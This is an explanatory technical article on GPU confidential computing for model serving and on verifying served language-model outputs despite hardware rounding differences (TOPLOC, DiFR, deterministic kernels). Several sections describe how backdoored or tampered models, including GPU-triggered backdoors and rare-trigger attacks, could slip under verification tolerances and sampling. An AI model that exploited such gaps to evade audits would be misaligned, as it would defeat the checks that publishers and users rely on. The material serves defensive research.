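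NVIDIA built the first commercial version of GPU confidential computing into its Hopper generation of chips. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the protected mode of the H100, a Hopper GPU, became generally available in June 2024. NVIDIA has since brought the feature to the next two generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Much of the design is secret, so Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced it together by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100 and comparing what they found with the company's patents.

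### From power-on to the model key

The company white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the set-up to the point where the GPU can run programs. Releasing a model key is a further step that is left to the publisher to design. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) explains the principle that an outside party verifies the virtual machine before sending it anything sensitive.

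Suppose the chatbot's publisher stores encrypted weights on a rented server and keeps the key on a machine of its own. The whole sequence could then run as follows:

1. The operator switches the GPU to protected mode and resets it. The GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and a firewall blocks the host from the protected part of device memory.
2. The host starts the virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory and records a hash of its starting software.
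3. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive keys for their later messages. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100, because different kinds of traffic use different ones.
4. A verifier program in the virtual machine checks the GPU's identity. Each GPU has a unique key, burned into the chip at the factory, and a chain of five certificates links it to NVIDIA. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver's copy, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others.
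5. The GPU signs a report with 64 records, which contain hashes of its firmware and settings. The verifier compares them with reference values from NVIDIA. CUDA programs can run only after this check succeeds.
6. The virtual machine sends the GPU's report and a signed report from the CPU to the publisher's key server. The server checks both, and compares the hash of the virtual machine's software with the version that the publisher approved.
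7. The key server encrypts the model key so that only this virtual machine can decrypt it, and sends it.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its own memory, then encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU. The GPU fetches this copy, checks it and decrypts it into the protected part of device memory.

The key server also has to reject old and borrowed reports. It can reject old ones by sending a fresh random number that the reports must include. Borrowed reports are harder to detect because a genuine report from a GPU in another building also has a valid signature. The publisher relies on the approved software in the virtual machine to check the GPU it actually uses, and the CPU's report is the evidence that this software is running. *C8s* (2026), a design for protected server clusters, therefore treats the CPU as the trust anchor and puts the GPU's evidence into one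 combined report.

### Which memory is encrypted

The weights are encrypted for most of their journey but not at its end.

| Where the data is | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's main memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| PCIe link and the buffer that the CPU and GPU share | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Device memory | Readable, but behind a firewall | Readable, but behind a firewall |
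| NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted |

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so all traffic passes through a shared buffer, often called a bounce buffer. The sender encrypts each message and adds an authentication tag, so the transfer fails if the host changes the message. Both ends also count messages and use the count in the encryption, so the host cannot successfully resend an old message.

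Sources disagree about whether device memory is encrypted. *C8s* says it is, but Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be readable there while the GPU works on them, and *CloakLM* agrees. Their account is more convincing, since NVIDIA's white paper also describes the GPU decrypting data before processing it. The difference matters for tampering. The tags protect data in transit, but once the weights have arrived, the firewall controls who can reach them and does not detect changed bits. If Rowhammer flipped bits in the protected region, the GPU would still depend on ECC to detect them.

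To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues read every position in a 16-megabyte range of addresses through which the host normally controls an H100. In protected mode, 99.78% of the positions returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA does not document most of these positions, so the researchers could not tell whether they were harmless and asked the company what they do.

Protected mode also prevents a GPU kernel that uses the protected region from accessing memory outside it. This could obstruct GPUBreach's route from a corrupted page table to the host, but Gu and colleagues did not test that attack.

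### Several linked GPUs

On Hopper, a protected virtual machine can use either one GPU or all eight in certain NVIDIA servers. With eight, the GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink without encryption. Someone who could tap the links or switches between the GPUs might read or change those results, and a changed result can produce a wrong answer even if the weights are intact. Blackwell encrypts this traffic for up to eight GPUs.

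NVIDIA lists Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as available. NVIDIA's article *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* describes the whole rack as a single protected environment, with encryption between CPUs and GPUs and among the GPUs. Its CPU comparison lists confidential computing as supported on Vera but not on its predecessor, Grace, the CPU in Grace Hopper. These claims come from the manufacturer, not from an independent test.

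A publisher needs valid evidence from every device that holds part of the model. *CloakLM* points out that a single unprotected machine or accelerator defeats the protection, so the key server's list of devices to check must include them all.

### What two valid reports establish

When both reports pass, the publisher knows that the CPU and GPU are genuine, assuming the manufacturers have kept their signing keys safe. It also knows that the GPU is in protected mode with firmware that matches NVIDIA's reference values, and that the virtual machine started with the approved software. On an ordinary rented server, the publisher would have to trust the operator about all of this.

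The attestation reports normally don't cover the model's weights, which the virtual machine loads after it has started. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin's customers can verify the "running workload" against reference measurements from NVIDIA. NVIDIA can supply measurements for its own firmware and drivers, but only the publisher knows which weights its chatbot should have.

A matching hash of the serving program means that the virtual machine started the approved version, including any bugs in it. If that version has a buffer overflow like the one Guo and colleagues planted, a user can send a malicious image, which the virtual machine encrypts like any other input. The GPU then decrypts the image and corrupts the weights. Both reports would still be valid, and the firewall would not help because the damage comes from a program allowed to use the protected region.

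The reports also do not guarantee that the system will keep behaving as approved. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can undermine the GPU's protection too, because the virtual machine has full control over the GPU's configuration. They cite a dozen studies of security flaws in AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates, so a key server should refuse reports from machines that have not installed them.

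### Measuring the weights at load

A publisher can narrow the largest of these gaps by making the approved serving program measure the weights. If the publisher encrypts the weight file with an authentication tag, as the GPU and driver do for their messages, the program will detect any altered byte when it decrypts the file. The operator could still supply an older model encrypted with the same key, perhaps one with a known backdoor, so the program also hashes the decrypted weights and compares the result with the digest of the version it is supposed to run.

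The program should then use the same bytes that it hashed, as in Li and colleagues' system for CPUs. Protected transfer extends this guarantee to the GPU, because a hostile host cannot change the weights on the link without causing an error.

The program can add the digest to the CPU's evidence so that outsiders can verify the result. Intel TDX has registers for measurements that a virtual machine makes after it starts, and the CPU includes their values in its signed reports. A customer could then check which model the server loaded and which program loaded it.

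The two reports would also support Sentry's assumption that the machine doing the check is secure. A digest computed on the GPU after the transfer would also detect mistakes in copying or converting the weights.

The digest in the report describes the weights at the time of loading. If a buffer overflow changes them a week later, a new report will still contain the old digest, because the CPU signs whatever the program last recorded and does not check device memory. The report will reflect the change only if the program measures the weights again, and an attacker who controls the program can make it record the old digest instead.

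### Weak points while the model runs

Gu and colleagues identified six routes by which data passes between the virtual machine and an H100, and found that NVIDIA had not fully protected all of them. The driver and the GPU's control processor encrypt the contents of their messages but leave the headers readable. A hostile host could alter some header fields to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The signals the driver uses to detect when the GPU has finished erasing memory are also unprotected. The researchers present these as possible attacks, not working ones, and recommend that NVIDIA encrypt the headers and signals too. They reported all their findings to the company.

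The researchers could not assess kernel launches, the route that matters most for inference, because NVIDIA's closed CUDA software handles them. They could see which keys the software requested but had to infer how it protects the GPU code and launch settings. Customers therefore have to trust NVIDIA to prevent a host from tampering with a launch.

Protected mode also takes away some of a defender's tools. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters, which ShadowScope needs. A development mode turns them back on, but NVIDIA intends it for tuning programs. Host software can no longer log CUDA calls, so any log of launches or of the path a program takes must be recorded inside the virtual machine.

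### Why transfers dominate the cost

Once data is in device memory, the GPU computes with it at normal speed, but protection adds work when commands or data cross the boundary between protected areas. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured this in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, using a server with Intel TDX and eight B200s, NVIDIA's Blackwell data-centre GPUs. They ran each test on the same machine with protection on and off.

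| Workload | GPUs | Serving software | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, inference | 1 | Unmodified | 34% to 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, inference | 1 | Patched | Median 1.2%, highest 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, inference | 4 | Patched | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, inference | 8 | Patched | 2.8% and 3.6% in two tests |
| Two in-house models, training | 8 | Not applicable | 10% to 13% |

Both authors work at Confidential.ai, whose name suggests a commercial interest in low figures. Their summary reports a loss of less than 1% for a patched server with one GPU, which matches the test that varied the number of simultaneous requests. The higher figures in the table come from varying the lengths of questions and replies. On eight GPUs, short replies of 256 tokens raised the loss to 14.4%.

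Kernel launches cause most of the slowdown on a single GPU. Sending one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the protected command must pass through an encrypted channel to the GPU's control processor. When a 9-billion-weight model ran on vLLM, a common serving program, the host sent about 185 commands for each step of generation. At roughly 12.3 extra microseconds each, these would add about 2.3 milliseconds per step, which almost exactly matches the measured increase from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Encryption used only 0.5% of the CPU's time, so faster encryption would barely help.

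Sending fewer commands reduces the slowdown. CUDA can record a series of launches as a "graph" and submit them all at once. In a small test program that imitated a language model, protection made each step 2.41 times slower with separate launches but only 1.04 times slower with a single graph. Larger models also slow down less because each launch starts more work. Consistent with this, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites a performance loss of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and nearly zero for one with 70 billion.

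The 34% to 39% loss has another cause. Serving software normally copies each new token to the host while the GPU starts on the next one. In protected mode, the unmodified software has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. The patch moves the copying to a separate worker so the GPU can continue.

Encrypting NVLink traffic slows multi-GPU workloads more when the GPUs communicate more. Encryption cut bandwidth by 11% to 18% and made small messages between GPUs take about four times as long. Splitting a model across more GPUs than it needs therefore increases the slowdown. Training slows the most because the GPUs exchange so much data.

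Protection slows large copies between main memory and the GPU far more, but a server makes such copies mainly when it loads a model. In one test, Asad and Grunseid measured about 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without it. In other tests, they measured about 10 with protection. At these speeds, loading the 70-billion-weight model onto two GPUs, with 70 gigabytes going to each, would take 7 to 20 seconds instead of 1.4.

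If copying from the GPU to the CPU is as slow as copying the other way, copying the weights back for a check every minute would occupy each link for between 12% and 33% of the time, compared with 1.8% on the unprotected link in the earlier example. Hashing the weights on the GPU avoids this transfer, so the case for checking them there is stronger in protected mode.

New hardware may remove some of the overhead by encrypting the PCIe link, which would make the shared buffer unnecessary. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this option for Blackwell with a compatible CPU. But according to Gu and colleagues, the release notes for NVIDIA's version 590 driver still list only the buffer method for Hopper and Blackwell, and Linux added initial support for the new method in February 2026.

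### Physical access to the server

*TEE.fail* (October 2025) reported that physical access to a CPU platform let researchers undermine the attestation that trust in the GPU depended on. Intel (2025) replied that such physical attacks remained out of scope for its protections. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

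These replies fit poorly with NVIDIA's white paper, which two months earlier had listed protection against "basic physical attacks" among its goals, including those that use devices attached to the main memory's connections. NVIDIA relies on the CPU to protect main memory, but the two CPU makers do not promise protection against such attacks. A publisher who reads only NVIDIA's documents could therefore overestimate what the combined system can withstand.

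The reports do not show who has physical access to the machine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that GPU attestation does not even show where the machine is. A server in a locked data centre and the same model of server on an attacker's workbench can both produce valid reports. The publisher therefore needs other evidence of the location, such as a contract with a known cloud provider and a list of the machines the provider has registered. The provider then becomes part of the trusted computing base again, at least for the security of its buildings.

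### Scrambling the weights in device memory

Weights that are readable in device memory concern publishers who fear theft. *CloakLM* argues that someone with direct access to the hardware, or who can bypass the firmware's access controls, could copy them from a GPU even in protected mode. Both NVIDIA and Gu and colleagues treat sophisticated physical attacks on the GPU as out of scope. Gu and colleagues add that probing memory inside the GPU's package could easily destroy the chip.

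The CloakLM software makes such a copy harder to use. It shuffles the weights within and between layers and scatters them across physical memory, while the serving program keeps a map to find them. It also shapes the traffic on the PCIe link to slow down anyone who copies data through it. The paper describes the aim as making theft harder, not guaranteeing secrecy. CloakLM assumes that the host's operating system and the driver can be trusted, so it cannot replace confidential computing on a server with a hostile operator. A publisher could use both.

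CloakLM addresses theft but does not check whether anyone has changed the weights. Scrambling might hinder an attacker who needs to change particular bits, as in BridgeHammer's backdoor attack. It would do little against an attacker who only wants to ruin the model, because that attacker can try one weight after another, as in GPUHammer, without knowing which layer each belongs to.

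## Checking outputs when different hardware gives different numbers

A verifier can check a server's answers by rerunning the same requests on a trusted machine. This test could expose altered weights, altered GPU code or wrong launch settings, because each can change an answer. The verifier needs no access to the server's memory, and an intruder with root on the server cannot falsify the trusted machine's result.

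*Hawkeye* (2026), a paper on numerical differences between GPUs, notes that even a correct computation may not match an auditor's rerun bit for bit. The auditor therefore has to work out whether a mismatch comes from tampering or from rounding.

### Why honest machines disagree

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits. Near 100 million, the format can represent only every eighth whole number, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. The result of a longer sum then depends on the order of the steps:

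- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A neural network adds up thousands of products for each intermediate result. A GPU splits a long sum among its threads and then combines the partial sums, and different GPUs split the sum differently. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a 100-by-100 table whose entries are all 0.01. The squares of the entries should add up to exactly 1, but an A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905.

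NVIDIA's libraries use different kernels on different GPUs, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. Much of the arithmetic runs on tensor cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices. NVIDIA does not document how these circuits round sums, and the rounding varies between GPU generations.

A single GPU can also give different answers to the same request. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. The AI company Thinking Machines argues in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that this is the main reason chatbots give inconsistent answers even with deliberate randomness turned off. The GPU kernels give the same result whenever they receive the same batch, but the batch size depends on how many other people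 are using the server.

That may not explain every case. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that four of 20 repeat runs of a fixed model on a fixed input produced different tokens. The researchers had not yet found the GPU kernel responsible.

### From a rounding difference to a different answer

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. At temperature zero, the server always picks the token with the highest score. Rounding differences rarely change which token that is, but they can when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer can then change too.

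Thinking Machines gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large language model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After 1,000 tokens there were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

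The effect is greater in models that reason at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes how small differences in early tokens can lead to a different chain of thought. Cooper and colleagues report that accuracy on a mathematics exam in this study varied by up to 9% when only the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size were changed.

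A verifier that generated its own answer would therefore learn little after the first differing token. Instead, it can run its copy of the model on the question and the complete answer from the provider (whoever runs the server). The model then calculates the scores at every position from the same preceding text, so an early difference does not affect later comparisons. This is also faster than generating an answer, because the GPU can process many known tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2*, which used this kind of check on computers run by strangers, reports that checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating.

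### TOPLOC: comparing the largest activations

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare activations, the intermediate results inside the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the last layer before the scores produces 4,096 activations per token. Storing them all would take about eight kilobytes per token, so the provider keeps a much smaller record:

1. After reading the question, and then once every 32 tokens, the provider finds the 128 activations furthest from zero.
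2. It calculates a polynomial that passes through these 128 points, with each activation's position as the input and its value as the output. It stores the coefficients, which take up 258 bytes with one extra number needed for decoding.
3. The verifier reruns the text and finds its own 128 largest activations.
4. The verifier puts their positions into the provider's polynomial and compares the results with its own values.

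TOPLOC uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. An activation near zero is often the difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in either can change it completely.

The values are in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Among values whose exponents match, it also fails if the fractions differ by an average of more than 10 or a median of more than 8, counted in steps of the last bit.

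| What differed between provider and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU: an A100, one RTX 4090 or two RTX 4090s | At most 20 | Pass |
| Software for the attention layers | At most 28 | Pass |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 | Fail |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the subject of poverty | At least 74 | Fail |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 | Fail |
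| Different model | At least 125 | Fail |

TOPLOC also detected answers that the provider had calculated with 16-bit numbers instead of the promised 32-bit ones. It made no errors in any of these tests, but Ong and colleagues set the limits after examining results for different GPUs and number formats, so part of this perfect score comes from data they had already used. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence that TOPLOC can detect large changes. The tests did not include a model with only a few altered weights, and the researchers say slight fine-tuning (further training) is much harder to detect.

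For a model with 13 billion weights, making the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token and a check took 81 milliseconds. A cryptographic proof takes far longer. *Seal, Then Sample* reports that a single inference took about 13.9 hours with a proof covering only five of the computation's 163 parts. But the verifier could check the proof in 46 seconds on a CPU without having the weights.

TOPLOC does not check how the server chose its tokens. A provider could write the answer with a cheaper model, run the finished text through the promised model, and submit a valid record. An intruder could similarly replace the answer before the server makes the record.

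### DiFR: comparing each chosen token

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks the choice of tokens directly. Chatbots usually choose tokens with some randomness, which comes from a generator that always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed. A verifier that knows the seed can repeat the provider's random choices.

In the version called Token-DiFR, the verifier calculates an adjusted score for each possible token *i*:

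*z*<sub>*i*</sub> = *l*<sub>*i*</sub> + *T* × *g*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *l*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's score for token *i*, *g*<sub>*i*</sub> is the random number for that token, and *T* is the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness. The server should choose the token with the highest adjusted score. The verifier measures how far the adjusted score of the provider's token falls below that maximum.

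Suppose the verifier's adjusted scores are 14.02 for "Queens" and 14.01 for "New". If the provider chose "New", the gap is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the provider chose a token with a score of 9.5, the gap is 4.52, which is much more suspicious. The verifier caps extreme gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

More than 98% of tokens usually match exactly and have a gap of zero, so detecting a small change can take thousands of tokens. The provider does no extra work and sends only its answer.

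Karvonen and colleagues tested three language models on A100 and H200 GPUs, using either one GPU or four, with an H200 as the verifier. The table shows the results for the hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest runs came from both types of GPU. The scores count only alarm settings with at most 1% false alarms. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

| Tokens examined | Wrong seed | Weights reduced to 4 bits | KV cache reduced to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
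|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's abstract claims a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens. That figure includes settings with many false alarms, and the score falls to 0.98 when false alarms are limited to 1%. The test detected the small change in temperature only when the provider and verifier used the same type and number of GPUs and the same software, and it could then do so within a few thousand tokens.

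### Adding a record of activations to DiFR

A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares activations as TOPLOC does. Both sides multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which condenses thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving the distance between the two sides' activations. Activation-DiFR needed only about four tokens to detect 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The next table gives the smallest record that was enough to detect an 8-bit KV cache in the same model with a score of 0.999.

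| Provider's GPU | Verifier's GPU | Activation-DiFR (bytes per token) | TOPLOC (bytes per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| A100 | H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

The records are small in every case, but using a different GPU made Activation-DiFR's record about 26 times larger. Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR can't show who or what chose the tokens, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both versions of DiFR when confidence matters most.

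Both versions require a copy of the weights, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that an auditor instead send requests that look like any other user's. After receiving the answers, the auditor asks the provider for a cryptographic proof of how closely those answers fit the promised model. The proof covers a statistical measure of that fit, so it doesn't require identical rounding.

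### Five public services

Karvonen and colleagues also tested five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public in November 2025. They used temperature zero, which needs no seed, and examined about 500,000 tokens from each company. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference model, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised.

Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template, the standard text that surrounds a user's question, and this probably explains much of their difference. A high score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. A low score doesn't rule out tampering, because a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

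### What fits within the tolerance

An operator who uses several kinds of GPU or serving software has to set the alarm threshold high enough for all of them, so small tampering can go unnoticed. The DiFR measurements for Qwen3-30B-A3B show how serious this problem can be. The averages below exclude the few tokens that the verifier's settings would have ruled out.

| Run | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Honest, on an A100 | 0.02 |
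| Honest, with Hugging Face's software on an H200 | 0.06 |
| KV cache reduced to 8 bits | 0.02 |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 0.05 |

On average, honest answers from the Hugging Face software differed more from the reference than answers from a model with 4-bit weights did. The researchers left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model because they considered the differences too large to be noise. They acknowledge that users must decide which differences to accept. An operator can avoid much of the problem by setting a separate threshold for each combination of GPU and software.

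Averages can also hide rare events. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that made the server choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. The ordinary average failed to detect it in Qwen3-30B-A3B. An average that ignored all but the largest gaps detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

A backdoor could affect even fewer requests. Suppose a verifier checks a random 1% of requests and an attacker uses the trigger in only ten. The chance that the verifier checks none of the ten is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If the other requests produce the same tokens as they would without the backdoor, checking their answers won't reveal it.

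Even if the verifier checks a triggered request, the attack might have changed only one important word. A large gap at that word would not prove tampering, because about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 4 in the honest A100 runs. The verifier could rerun the request on the same type of GPU with the same software. If the gap remains, an honest difference between the machines is less likely to be the cause.

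Neither the TOPLOC nor the DiFR paper reports testing against a backdoor like the one in BridgeHammer. Such a backdoor might also affect ordinary answers, but in one of BridgeHammer's models the effect was small enough to overlook.

### Making the results identical

If honest machines always gave the same result, the verifier would need no tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built on this principle, in which independent machines rerun a request and check that the outputs match exactly. Even a one-bit difference between honest machines would make the comparison ambiguous.

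Thinking Machines achieved this on one type of machine by writing GPU kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a test, a server running an 8-billion-weight model took 42 seconds with the new kernels to produce 1,000 short answers, about 60% longer than the 26 seconds it took before. The company had not put much effort into making the kernels fast, so other versions may do better.

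The code was a demonstration for the serving program vLLM. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that users increasingly ask for deterministic inference in such programs. The LLM-42 system generates tokens with the usual fast GPU kernels, then checks them using a fixed order of additions and rolls back if a token differs. According to Cooper and colleagues, only requests that require determinism need the extra work.

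Neither method gives identical results on different types of GPU. An earlier approach, LayerCast, reduces the problem by storing weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32, which makes rounding errors smaller and changed tokens rare. But the underlying numbers still differ. Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast on seven matrix multiplications, and none gave identical results across an A100, an L40S and an H100.

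The researchers' own system, ReproFuse, gave identical results on all three GPUs in all seven cases. It fixes the order of additions according to the size of the matrices and uses ordinary arithmetic instructions instead of tensor cores. These instructions follow a published standard and round the same way on every GPU. ReproFuse generated text 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. But it covers only the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, so the attention layers could still produce differences.

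The verifier also needs exactly the same input. Llama 3.2's template normally inserts the current date into the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests over two days, the change of date made as many as 37.6% of prompts appear to give different answers on different GPUs. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the effect of the hardware.

Another solution is to leave the server as it is and imitate its rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes software that reproduces the results of several NVIDIA GPUs without needing the same hardware. The auditor needs the right information about the original run, and the order in which the GPU kernels add numbers must not depend on which threads finish first. Rounding errors are then useful evidence of which hardware and software produced an answer. *Hawkeye* imitates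 tensor cores on a CPU, but Cooper and colleagues describe it as about ten times slower.

An exact comparison would be most useful if it covered the scores as well as the chosen tokens. Changing a weight usually alters the scores slightly, even on a request without the trigger, so checking ordinary requests could expose a backdoor added to the weights after release. Altered GPU code could still go undetected if it did exactly the same arithmetic as the original until the trigger appeared. A backdoor already in the publisher's model would also go undetected, because the trusted copy would contain it too and the outputs would match.

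### Models that behave differently on different GPUs

Rounding differences can themselves be a security problem. Möller and colleagues showed that an attacker who modifies a model before a customer deploys it can make the model classify a chosen image correctly on one GPU and incorrectly on another. The image needs no special mark because the choice of GPU triggers the error.

The researchers tested three image classifiers on H100, A100, A40 and Quadro RTX 6000 GPUs, and on an A100 divided with Multi-Instance GPU. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time, except on one pair of set-ups that computed identical results for one of the classifiers. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original accuracy. Calculating in 32 bits did not prevent the attack, although higher precision makes accidental differences rarer.

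The attack affects only a few images that the attacker has chosen in advance, and it stopped working when the researchers tried more than four. They did not test language models or other manufacturers' hardware.

A customer might test such a model on a small GPU, see the right answer, and then get the wrong one from a larger GPU in production. Rerunning requests may not catch the error, because a verifier using the same type of GPU as production would get the same wrong answer, and one using a different GPU might see a difference small enough to dismiss as rounding.

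Möller and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model on a small amount of clean data before deploying it. One training step reduced the attack's success rate to 6% or less, and three steps reduced it to below 1%. Lowering precision and adding noise to the input weakened the attack less reliably, and changing the batch size worked only in some cases. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the customer has to hash and sign the new version before using it as the reference for later checks.
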